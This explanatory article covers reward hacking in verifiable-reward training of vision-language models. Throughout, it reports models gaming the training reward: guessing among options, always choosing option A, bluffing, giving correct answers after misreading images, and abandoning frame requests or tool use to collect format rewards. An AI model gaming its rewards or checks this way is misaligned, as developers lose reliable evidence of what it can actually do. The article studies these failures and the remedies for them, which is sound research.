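# Reward hacking in verifiable-reward training of vision-language models

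## What does the training reward check, and what does it leave unchecked?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach VLMs to reason about diagrams, charts and photographs. The model writes out a solution, a program compares the final answer with a stored reference answer, and a match earns a reward that makes similar solutions more likely. The method needs questions with known answers, but no human grader or worked solutions. Because the program checks only the final answer and, usually, the layout of the response, a model can earn the reward after misreading the image or without solving the problem at all. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the training reward through behaviour that does not serve the task the reward is meant to measure.

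### One question on its way through training

Suppose a diagram shows a triangle ABC with 50° marked at A and 60° at B, and the text asks for the angle at C in degrees. The reference answer is 70. The model receives the image and text together and produces several rollouts, each a complete solution with its reasoning and final answer. The rollouts differ because the sampling is random. Two early VLM experiments, *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), sampled eight rollouts per question.

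An answer extractor, which is code or sometimes another model, then takes the final answer from each rollout, typically from between a pair of tags. A verifier compares it with the reference. Simple string matching would reject too many correct answers, so the rules depend on the kind of answer. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trained VLMs on geometry, used a symbolic check for formulas, so that 2πr and (2r)π count as equal. It accepted numbers within 1% of the reference and required an exact match on multiple-choice questions. Some developers use a model for the comparison, as *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) does for its checkable tasks.

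The reward rule, whatever its form, does not take the image as input. *MIRL* (2026) sets the reward to 1 if the extracted answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR for VLMs as closely parallel to the text-only version, the main difference being that the model receives an image along with the question. Its reward is computed from only the response and the reference answer.

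A second check concerns layout. The instructions ask for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and a rollout that complies earns a format reward whether or not its answer is right. The usual combination is a weighted sum:

R = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × format

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1, and w sets how much of the reward depends on the answer. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, the documentation for part of a training library, describes one such function that gives format a default weight of 0.1, so a right answer in the right format scores 1 and a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1. Zhou and colleagues gave format more weight, with one point each for accuracy and format, which is equivalent to w = 0.5. *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch* (2026) did the same. *Think-Capture* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter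 VLM on spatial questions with an accuracy reward plus 0.5 for format.

### From scores to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics, turns these scores into a training signal by comparing the rollouts for one question with each other. Each rollout i in a group of G gets an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

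Here, std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text) if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. The update multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to remove the incentive for moving the model very far in a single step. Many runs also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

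If two of the eight rollouts for the triangle reach the correct answer, 70, the mean accuracy reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Adding the format reward doesn't change these advantages if all eight rollouts comply with the format. With w = 0.9, the scores become 1 and 0.1, but subtracting the new mean and dividing by the new standard deviation gives the same values.

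A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct. Its advantage is +2.65 if it is the only correct one of the eight, but +0.38 if seven are correct. A lone correct rollout therefore gets the largest advantage whether it reached the answer by sound reasoning or by luck. When all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't favor any rollout in the group over another.

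Here is one way the group could look:

| Number of rollouts | Angles read from the diagram | Final answer | Accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 50°, B = 60° | 70 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | A = 40°, B = 60° | 70, after a slip in subtraction | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | A = 50°, B = 60° | 80, after a slip in subtraction | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | A = 40°, B = 60° | 80 | 0 | −0.58 |

*DeepSeekMath* assigns a rollout's advantage to each of its tokens, and *SAEPO* (2026) describes this as still typical of GRPO training. So in the second row, the update equally reinforces the sentence that misreads angle A as 40° and the subtraction error that happened to cancel the misreading. In the third row, the model read both angles correctly, but the update makes that reading less likely because of a later mistake.

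For this question the damage is small. The advantages of the rollouts that read the angle correctly (50°) sum to about +1.15, and those of the rollouts that misread it (40°) sum to about −1.15, because misreading the angle usually leads to a wrong answer. The case for outcome rewards in vision is that they can improve perception as a side effect wherever reading the image correctly makes a right answer more likely. But if the question's text already states the angles, or there are only a few options to choose from, a rollout that misreads the diagram may be right about as often as one that reads it correctly. The advantages for each reading then cancel out, and the reward doesn't favour the correct one.

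### What earns credit without a check

*Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows examples of such cases from MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams. In one, a GRPO-trained model treated expressions for side lengths as angles but still reached the correct answer. In another, it misidentified a three-dimensional shape but still derived the right formula. Either response could have received the full reward during training.

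The reward doesn't check the reasoning between image and answer either. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a text-only setting where they could compute the true reasons. The task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Across pairs of explanations of unequal quality, a check of the decision alone favoured the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is about chance. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter text-only model against that check, nearly every rollout soon had the right decision, and 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal. The reasons could still have improved considerably, but the reward had already reached its maximum.

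The format reward requires reasoning tags but doesn't check what is written between them. Zhou and colleagues saw the effect of this when they trained an instruction-tuned VLM with 2 billion parameters. Its accuracy on CV-Bench, a benchmark of spatial and counting questions, rose from 55.6% to 66.0%, but its reasoning shrank to generic filler. When asked which of two objects was closer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance to each, and then gave an answer. The gain in accuracy may well be genuine, but the written reasoning is not evidence for or against that.

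### Why developers chose this reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a text-only project that replaced the usual learned reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer) with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's text-only reasoning model, made the approach popular. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a rule-based accuracy reward and a format reward, and trained with GRPO, sampling 16 outputs per question. One of its models, which had not been fine-tuned on human-written solutions, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition.

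*DeepSeek-R1* reports that learned reward models get hacked in large-scale training and that retraining them takes substantial compute, so its reasoning tasks used none. An appendix documents the hacking on general tasks, where training did use a learned reward model. As training against a learned "helpfulness" reward continued, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The last stage of training used such rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

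So the rule-based reward was itself a defence against reward hacking, and it had that reputation when vision researchers adopted it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replications of the text-only recipe that appeared within months. Shen and colleagues argued that rules can grade many visual tasks too, because these tasks already come with exact annotations. Their own tasks suited the method better than geometry does. To locate an object in a photograph, the model draws a box and is rewarded for its overlap with the annotated box, so checking the answer also checks perception. An angle in degrees takes several steps to derive from a diagram, so checking it tests perception only indirectly. Even with boxes, Shen and colleagues reported reward hacking in object detection, and they scaled down the reward for responses that listed more boxes than the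 annotation contained.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that anchoring the reward to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. This is close to right for formal proofs, where the checker tests very nearly what the developer wants. On a diagram question, however, the program checks a number, while the developer wants a model that can read diagrams. The survey also says that solutions may pass verification and still fail to generalize, which undermines most of its claim.

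### Reward hacking, overfitting and plain error

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking through the gap between a proxy reward, the score used in training, and the true objective it is meant to represent. Hacking occurs when optimization shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. They trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

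Researchers disagree about whether true performance has to fall for something to count as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition requires a fall, as do Arunkumar and colleagues. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a text-only study, requires only that the reward rise through flaws in the verification without any improvement on the intended task. The looser definition suits image questions better. A model that learns to guess more cleverly may lose no skill it had before, but the developer can't tell from its rising reward whether it reads images any better.

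Reward hacking differs from overfitting because a hack can work just as well on new questions. An overfitted model has learned its training questions too specifically and does worse on new ones, so testing it on new questions reveals the problem. But a model that guesses among four options will be right about as often on new questions as on old ones, and a new test graded by the same program will still count its lucky guesses as correct.

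Ordinary errors differ from reward hacking because they earn no reward. In HopChain, annotators sorted wrong answers from a large VLM after RLVR training, 20 per benchmark, and misperception was the largest category. Those misreadings lose the model reward, as they should. Reward hacking occurs among the rollouts known as false positives, which the verifier rewards as correct even though the answer, the reasoning or the reading of the image is wrong.

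A false positive alone doesn't prove that training caused it, since a model can also earn reward by luck before training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. They take the responses on which the trained model earns more reward than the earlier one did, and have a much larger VLM judge how many are hacks. If hacks are more common there than among the trained model's responses overall, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad outputs, and the researchers conclude that training is creating failures as well as inheriting them. The judge is a better grader than the training reward, but it is also a model and makes mistakes.

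### Four ways to earn reward without doing the task

A model can learn to exploit the reward check without representing the verifier or intending to deceive it. Rollouts vary at random, and when some happen to contain a behaviour that the check rewards, the update makes that behaviour more common in the next batch. The survey by Wang and colleagues also covers models that reason explicitly about how developers evaluate them, but random variation and selection are enough to produce every exploit described here. Words like "exploit" and "fool" are shorthand for the result and don't imply intent.

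Four exploits matter most for VLMs. On a multiple-choice question, the model can pick an option without working out the answer, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. It can earn the format reward for a wrong answer by putting the tags in the right order. It can produce text that the extractor or verifier mishandles, so that a response without a correct answer is marked correct. It can also give the correct answer after misreading the image, as in the rollout that mistook 50° for 40°.

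## How does guessing among options earn reward?

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade because the verifier only has to compare two letters. But a model that can't interpret the image still has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer when there are four options.

### The odds of a lucky rollout

Sampling in groups gives a guessing model several tries at each question. When eight rollouts guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. For an open-ended question where a blind guess is right 1% of the time, the chance would be 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%.

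On average, two of the eight guesses are right. In about 27% of groups, only one guess is right, and it gets the largest possible advantage.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a study of VLMs, give the probability that a group mixes right and wrong answers, as GRPO needs in order to learn from accuracy:

P_mix = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each of G rollouts is correct with probability p, the chance that the group contains both correct and incorrect answers is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For eight random guesses among four options, this is about 90%, not far below the maximum of 99% at p = 0.5. A question far beyond the model therefore looks like one of useful difficulty.

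Guessing can defeat a common filter. *Youtu-VL* (2026), which trains a VLM with reinforcement learning in three stages, discards groups whose rewards barely vary and groups in which nothing earns a positive reward. An open question the model can't answer will usually fail that test, but a four-option question it can't answer would pass nine times in ten. *Youtu-VL* avoids the problem by removing multiple-choice and true/false questions beforehand, because they are open to random guessing.

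Partial credit makes it even easier to earn reward by guessing. *Asking like Socrates* (2025), which trains VLMs on satellite and aerial images, uses questions with several right options and gives credit for each option the model correctly selects or leaves out. A model that flipped a coin for each of four options would get two right on average, but would have only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

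### When guessing becomes a habit

A model learns very little from lucky guesses alone. If it picks at random, the rewarded rollouts on a question share only the option they chose, and the right option on the next question will usually have a different letter and different content. The rewarded rollouts vary in length, wording and reading of the image just as the unrewarded ones do, so over many questions the updates strengthen each of these features about as often as they weaken it. These updates are mostly noise, which slows learning, although a model that sees the same question many times may also memorise its answer.

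Guessing becomes more common in training when it earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the rollouts on a hard question guess at random and are right 25% of the time. The other half work through the problem, but their flawed reasoning often leads to a distractor, so they are right only 15% of the time. The group's expected average is 20%. On average, guesses score five percentage points above it and honest attempts five points below, so GRPO makes guessing more common. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this effect but not its direction, because every right answer earns the same reward.

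A few sound solutions are enough to reverse the result. Let q be the share of honest attempts with sound reasoning, and assume that these are always right while the rest are right 15% of the time. Honest attempts then score q + 0.15(1 − q) on average, which exceeds the 25% from guessing once q is above about 12%. Guessing therefore earns more only on questions that the model rarely solves properly, which could be common early in training or when the data is too hard.

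Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice in text-only models. In one task, the model judges a Python function. It can say the function is correct, which earns a fixed reward without any check, or say it has a bug, which earns a reward only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. Saying that a buggy function is correct is a bluff. They derive that, on any one question, GRPO pushes the model toward whichever answer has the higher expected reward, but only while the group of sampled responses contains both answers.

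In seven experimental conditions, no run ended in wholesale bluffing if honest attempts earned more reward than bluffs at the start. Some runs in which honest attempts initially earned slightly less also avoided this outcome, because honest attempts improved before bluffing replaced them. In one set of four such runs, honest answers became rare and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the set but rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that improving earned no extra reward, all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

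These experiments are an imperfect parallel to multiple choice, because a bluff in them always earns reward, while a guess among options earns it a quarter of the time. They still suggest that a model that starts out worse than chance on a question won't necessarily end up guessing. If careful work improves quickly enough, it can come to earn more reward than guessing.

### How distractors change the odds

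Random picking isn't the only way to be right for the wrong reason. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, a text-only study, write the chance that a rollout with flawed reasoning is nevertheless correct as:

P(correct | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here, n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance that flawed reasoning still leads the model to the right option when it isn't guessing at random. The value of s depends on the distractors.

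The rollouts that misread the triangle's 50° angle as 40° calculate 80° for the angle at C. If 80 is among the options, they choose it and get no reward. If the options are 70, 25, 130 and 155, a model that picks the one nearest its calculated answer chooses 70 and gets the reward. The other three options are weak distractors, so s is high.

With λ set at 0.5 for illustration, the formula gives these chances of a reward after flawed reasoning:

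| Number of options | Weak distractors (s = 0.6) | Strong distractors (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 30% |
| 4 | 42.5% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% |

Stronger distractors cut the chance that a rollout with flawed reasoning earns reward by 25 percentage points in every row, while going from four options to ten cuts it by only 7.5. The chance is slightly lower with two options and a strong distractor than with ten options and weak ones. Multiplying each figure by the share of rollouts with flawed reasoning gives the share of all rollouts that earn undeserved reward.

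Guo and colleagues then tested both factors on about 9,400 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. They made versions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options by keeping the right answer and varying the number of randomly chosen wrong answers. They trained two text-only models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on each version and tested every resulting model on all five versions.

Matching the number of answer options in training to the number in the test mattered more than training with more options, which did not reliably produce a better model. On ten-option questions, Llama scored 52.44% after training with two options and 58.61% after training with ten. On two-option questions, it scored 80.27% after two-option training and 76.98% after ten-option training. Qwen2 and a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

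Part of the reason may be that the models learned to favor particular letters. After two-option training, in which only A and B had earned rewards, both of the smaller models chose those letters too often on ten-option questions, even though the right answers were spread evenly over ten letters. Training on a mixture of option counts was a reasonable compromise, and on average came within half a point of the best single count for both models.

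To test distractor strength, the researchers cut each question to two options and chose the distractor by how often the model picked it when it was wrong. These were the results on the ten-option test:

| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest distractors is large, especially for Qwen2. But the strongest distractor beat a random one by less than a point, so the experiment is much better evidence that weak distractors hurt than that very strong ones help. With the weakest distractors, the share of questions on which every rollout was right rose quickly, and those questions gave GRPO no training signal. Responses also became shorter, which is consistent with the model learning to dismiss the implausible option and answer without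 much reasoning. Guo and colleagues point to an earlier text-only medical project, Med-RLVR, in which models learned to skip the reasoning and answer directly.

The proposed remedy, Iterative Distractor Curation, creates wrong options, or distractors, that mislead the model in training. A language model writes new distractors, and the model in training answers the question several times with them included. The method keeps each distractor that the model picks at least once. Once there are enough, each round compares a new candidate with the weakest distractor kept so far and keeps whichever misleads the model more. After seven rounds, the method selects the full set of options on which the model was least accurate. A separate check removes any distractor that means the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". It found at least one of these in 222 of 5,000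 questions.

The researchers trained on medical exam questions and averaged accuracy over five medical tests. Curation raised Qwen2's average from 40.89% with the original options to 42.62%, and Llama's from 49.45% to 51.90%. In a sample of 200 responses, graded by a judge model with human verification, the share with a right answer but flawed reasoning was 26% without curation and 11% with it. The whole procedure added less than a tenth to total computing time.

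The accuracy gains call for caution, partly because four of the five tests are themselves multiple choice and so favour a method that keeps the options. The researchers also repeated the comparison with three random seeds, but the averages they list for ordinary RLVR, 39.33% and 48.59%, are nearly identical to the untrained models' scores in the main comparison, so it is unclear whether the repeats confirm an advantage over ordinary RLVR or only over no training. The drop in undeserved rewards is more direct evidence that curation works as intended.

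### Can a distractor be too strong?

Strong distractors could, in principle, make guessing more attractive. A random pick is right 1/n of the time whatever the other options are, while a strong distractor reduces what flawed reasoning earns. In the notation used above, honest attempts score q + (1 − q)s on average, so guessing pays better whenever

q < (1/n − s)/(1 − s)

With s = 0.1, the threshold is 44% for two options and 17% for four. With ten options it is zero, because flawed reasoning then earns as much as a guess. These thresholds are also derived rather than measured, but they suggest that strong distractors are riskiest when there are few options and the model rarely reasons soundly.

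Guo and colleagues' two-option experiment shows no sign of a drift towards guessing. Training with the strongest distractors led to longer responses than training with the weakest, whereas guessing would have led to shorter ones. But both models could answer most of these questions, scoring close to 80% on two-option tests after ordinary two-option training, so honest attempts probably earned more reward than guesses throughout.

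A data set on which the model does worse than chance would be a harder test, and curating questions for low accuracy moves the data set in that direction. For VLMs, the natural strong distractors are the answers that common misreadings produce. Including them as options would stop a misreading from earning reward, as 80 does in the triangle problem. But if the model nearly always misreads a diagram, these distractors would also make it earn less reward by looking at the diagram than by picking a letter blindly. Before training, a developer could check for this by sampling answers to each question and setting aside the questions on which accuracy is clearly below 1/n.

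### When the right answer is always option A

A fixed rule for choosing an option can earn far more reward than random guessing if the data has a pattern. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, deliberately created the most extreme case, using text-only models. They turned grade-school arithmetic problems into four-option questions, with distractors based on common mistakes. The right answer was in random positions in one version of the 1,266 training questions and was always option A in the other. All labels were correct in both versions, and only the position of the right answer differed.

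The researchers used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with one reward for format and another for choosing the right letter. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answers in random positions. After training on the shuffled version, Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 67% accurate and chose A 33% of the time. After training on the always-A version, it was about 26% accurate, roughly chance, and chose A 99% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

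Always choosing A earned the full reward in training, so it scored better than attempting the problem for any model that sometimes made mistakes. This may help explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't adopt the shortcut, since a model that is nearly always right gains little from it. But size didn't reliably prevent the problem, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. The training schedule probably also encouraged the shortcut, because models answered with only a letter in the first stage and couldn't work through the problem in writing.

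Some models could still do the arithmetic. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. Comparing the last number in the reasoning with the right answer showed this kind of mismatch in 19% of that model's responses, while using a judge model gave 66%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the method, but after shuffled training both figures were close to zero or in single digits.

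Mishra and colleagues then gave the biased models another 200 training steps with shuffled answers. Several recovered, but not all fully. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark not used in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of choosing A had risen from 27% to 77%. After the corrective training, two of its three runs still chose A about 84% of the time. The same model also had to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased version chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing based on the letter.

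Real training data won't have a pattern this strong, and the tests were small. But the experiment shows that checking labels one at a time isn't enough, because every label here was correct. Developers also have to check how often the correct answer appears in each position.

### Guessing on image questions

Measuring how much VLMs guess takes some care, because a model without the image can also be right by using clues in the text. Ye and colleagues separate the two by subtracting chance. If a_image is accuracy with the image, a_blind is accuracy without it and c is the accuracy of random choice, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives without the image is:

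ρ = (a_blind − c)/(a_image − c)

They applied this to a 3-billion-parameter VLM before any reinforcement learning. Without images, the model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, the figures fell to 27% and 66%. Most of the blind success on BLINK was therefore luck, while the text of the MathVerse questions contained a lot of the information needed to answer them. Adding more options would reduce luck but do little about a question that states the angles in words.

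Benchmark scores by answer format give weaker evidence of the same effect. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about satellite and aerial images, reports average scores across VLMs of 52.6% on single-choice questions, 47.5% on true/false questions and 9.0% on fill-in-the-blank questions. A coin flip would get about 50% on true/false questions, so the 47.5% average is not evidence of ability. The low fill-in-the-blank score may partly reflect harder questions and stricter grading, so the difference between formats doesn't measure guessing alone.

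Neither result shows what training does. Ye and colleagues tested this by training the same 3-billion-parameter VLM on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain gray canvas. Its accuracy on new problems, tested with real images, rose by 12.5 points from 17.5%, compared with a gain of 23.8 points after training with real images. In a 7-billion-parameter model, gray-canvas training produced 78% of the gain from real images. So a model that could only guess or work from the text could still earn much of the reward, and a rising score did not show that the model was learning to see. The experiment doesn't separate lucky guesses from clues in the text, or from skills such as algebra that don't need a picture.

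### What each remedy costs

Removing the options is the most direct remedy. Guo and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two reasoning models, either discard multiple-choice questions or make them open-ended. For VLMs, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) converts a question only if a model judges that it still makes sense without its options and has a single correct answer. Questions such as "Which of the following is true?" can't be converted under this rule, so they must either be dropped or stay in multiple-choice form, where guessing can still earn reward.

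Conversion also discards distractors that experts wrote to catch particular misunderstandings. It makes grading harder too, because a rule can compare letters, but comparing "a red van" with "a crimson minibus" requires judgement. A model could learn to fool the verifier instead of guessing among options. In Guo and colleagues' text-only medical experiments, three ways of converting or filtering questions left Qwen2's average no better than training on the original options, and raised Llama's by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Conversion helped less than distractor curation on average, though all three versions beat curation for Llama on the one short-answer test.

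Open questions can also be guessable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a text-only model, warns that guessable questions can teach a model to guess partway through its reasoning instead of deriving the answer. Beam's developers removed multiple-choice and yes/no questions from the mathematics and science data, along with open questions that have only a few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix. They also removed questions whose answers were unusually common across the data set, such as 0, 1 or π. Image questions probably need similar filtering. A model asked to count chairs can do fairly well by guessing a small number, and angles in textbook diagrams are often 30°, 45°, 60° or 90°.

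Some VLM researchers have instead added options to open questions, because letters are easy to grade. In *Zooming without Zooming v2*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) generated questions that require a model to combine details from several parts of an image. They gave each question four shuffled options, all in the same format so that the format wouldn't reveal the answer. Training on these questions raised a 4-billion-parameter VLM's average over 25 benchmarks from 49.41 to 54.79, and two larger models improved by about five points each. Multiple-choice rewards can clearly be useful, but without a training run on the same questions in open form, we can't tell how much more the model might have learned that way.

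Wei and colleagues checked that their questions depended on the image. They hid the relevant regions one at a time and rejected a question if the answer stayed the same in more than one of these tests. But they did this before adding the options, so the check couldn't catch clues in the options themselves, such as the right answer being the only long one. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which covers questions about video with sound, addresses the length clue by instructing the model that writes the options to keep their lengths within 10–15% of each other.

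Shuffling the options takes almost no effort and stops a model from gaining an advantage by always answering A. The model still has a one-in-four chance of a lucky guess, and weak distractors are still easy to eliminate. Shuffling also breaks options that refer to others by letter, such as "both A and B", so these need rewriting first.

Another approach keeps the options but drops any question that a model can answer without seeing the image or video. OmniReasoner gives each question and its options to a second model that can't see the video, and discards the questions that model solves with high confidence. *CapRL++* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions to reward image and video captions, keeps only questions that require visual perception. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the model answer each question four times without the image.

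The cut-off in such a filter matters because, with four options, four blind guesses include at least one right answer 68% of the time. Rejecting a question after a single blind success would therefore discard most of the questions that need the image. Rejecting a question only after at least three right answers out of four would wrongly discard only about 5% of them, but it would keep many questions that are partly guessable.

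A filter may also go out of date. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a text-only study of legal exam questions, removed the questions that one model could answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, that model scored 20.4% on the remaining questions, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same test. Reinforcement learning is meant to make a model stronger, so during training it may become able to guess answers that it couldn't guess at the start. Developers would have to repeat the filtering with the current model, which would take more sampling and shrink the data set.

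Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by designing questions that are hard to guess. Their images are plots of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Without the image, a 7-billion-parameter VLM was right only 0.3% of the time. They trained it with the ordinary accuracy and format rewards, and its accuracy on more crowded plots than it had seen in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 steps, a control model trained on gray canvases had gained essentially nothing. The method is limited because the right answers came from the program that drew the plots, whereas questions about photographs need a person or another model to supply the answer.

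## When does the reward for correct formatting backfire?

Models state their answers in many ways, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and a program can't grade an answer it can't find. Developers therefore ask models to use tags and add a format reward for doing so. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format a weight of 0.1, and describes the format term as a small incentive for responses that a program can parse. But a model can get the format reward on any question, however hard, without looking at the image, and the most reliable way to get it is often to give a short guess.

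### How a guess can earn more than an attempt

In a hypothetical example, a model can answer a four-option question in two ways. A direct guess is always well formatted and is right 25% of the time. A longer attempt is well formatted only 70% of the time, because it has more chances to leave a tag open or reach the length limit. When it is well formatted, it is right 60% of the time, so 42% of longer attempts are both well formatted and right. A badly formatted response earns nothing, since the extractor finds no answer in it.

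With equal weights, the guess earns 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 on average, and the attempt earns 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.56. GRPO would therefore make guessing more common, even though the attempt is right much more often. Other reward rules give different results:

| Reward rule | Direct guess | Longer attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.625 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 for accuracy, 0.1 for format | 0.325 | 0.448 |
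| Gating: 1 if right and well formatted, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong, −1 if badly formatted | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Gating means giving one reward only if another condition is met. Here, a response must be formatted correctly to earn the accuracy reward, and correct formatting earns nothing by itself. The last rule is equivalent to weighting the two rewards equally, though it looks like a stricter version of gating. Its three possible scores are evenly spaced, as they are with equal weights (0, 0.5 and 1), and GRPO's advantages don't change when every score is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number.

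More generally, let g be the accuracy of a guess, f the share of attempts that are well formatted, and a the accuracy of those attempts. With a weight of w on accuracy, the attempt earns more when

(1 − w)/w < (fa − g)/(1 − f)

The left side is the size of the format reward relative to the accuracy reward. The right side is the attempt's lead in accuracy divided by its deficit in formatting. In the example, the right side is 0.17/0.30, so guessing earns more reward if the format reward exceeds about 57% of the accuracy reward. A format reward half the size of the accuracy reward, as in Think-Capture, would be just small enough for the attempt to earn more.

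The limit rises as formatting improves. With equal weights, the attempt earns a higher average reward than the guess once it is well formatted more than 78% of the time. The format term has no effect when every rollout in a group is well formatted, so the risk of backfiring is greatest early in training or when the format is hard to get right. But a model may stop making longer attempts before it learns to format them reliably, and GRPO can't reinforce responses that no longer appear among the rollouts.

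A small format weight also protects less than the table suggests, because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If eight rollouts are all wrong and six are well formatted, those six get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73, whether the format weight is 0.5 or 0.1, because only their formatting differs. On questions the model can't yet answer, a small format reward therefore affects the update as much as a large one. Under gating, all eight would score zero and the group would have no effect.

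### Video models that stopped looking

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a 7-billion-parameter VLM that answers questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames spread across the video. Before answering, it can request more frames from a particular segment or ask for the frame number at a given time. Each of these actions must follow a fixed syntax.

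When the researchers added a format reward, the model soon stopped using actions to look at the video. They explain that if the format reward is about as large as the accuracy reward, answering immediately, even at random, is a low-risk way to get some reward, while taking an action risks a format error and a reward of zero. In an ablation (a comparison with one component changed) on the video-reasoning benchmark Video-Holmes, action use fell rapidly early in training when the format reward was included. This is direct evidence that the reward discouraged looking at the video, though it doesn't establish how much this reduced accuracy.

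He and colleagues dropped the format reward. They didn't need it, because the program that carries out the model's actions ends a rollout when it meets an invalid one, and the rollout then can't earn the accuracy reward. A version whose reinforcement learning used only Video-Holmes training questions scored 56.1% on that benchmark, up from 27.8% for the starting model. The final model, trained on a broader mix of questions, scored 46.8%. Both gains also reflect supervised fine-tuning, the ability to request frames and a bonus for useful actions.

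When the model received the bonus for any action, it sometimes repeated the same action in a loop while its reasoning collapsed into meaningless text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was right stopped this, although in some rollouts the model still requested different frames from the ones it had named in its reasoning.

Rewards for efficient tool use can also backfire. *S1-VL* (2026), from ScienceOne AI, describes a 32-billion-parameter VLM that can write code to crop or enlarge scientific images. Its original reward included a term for efficient tool use, which gave full credit when the model used no tools at all. Rollouts that used a tool were also subject to an extra check on the cropped image, so answering directly earned reward more reliably. The model stopped using tools entirely. The developers then gave zero efficiency credit to rollouts without a tool call and added a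 bonus for making at least one, which ended the collapse in tool use.

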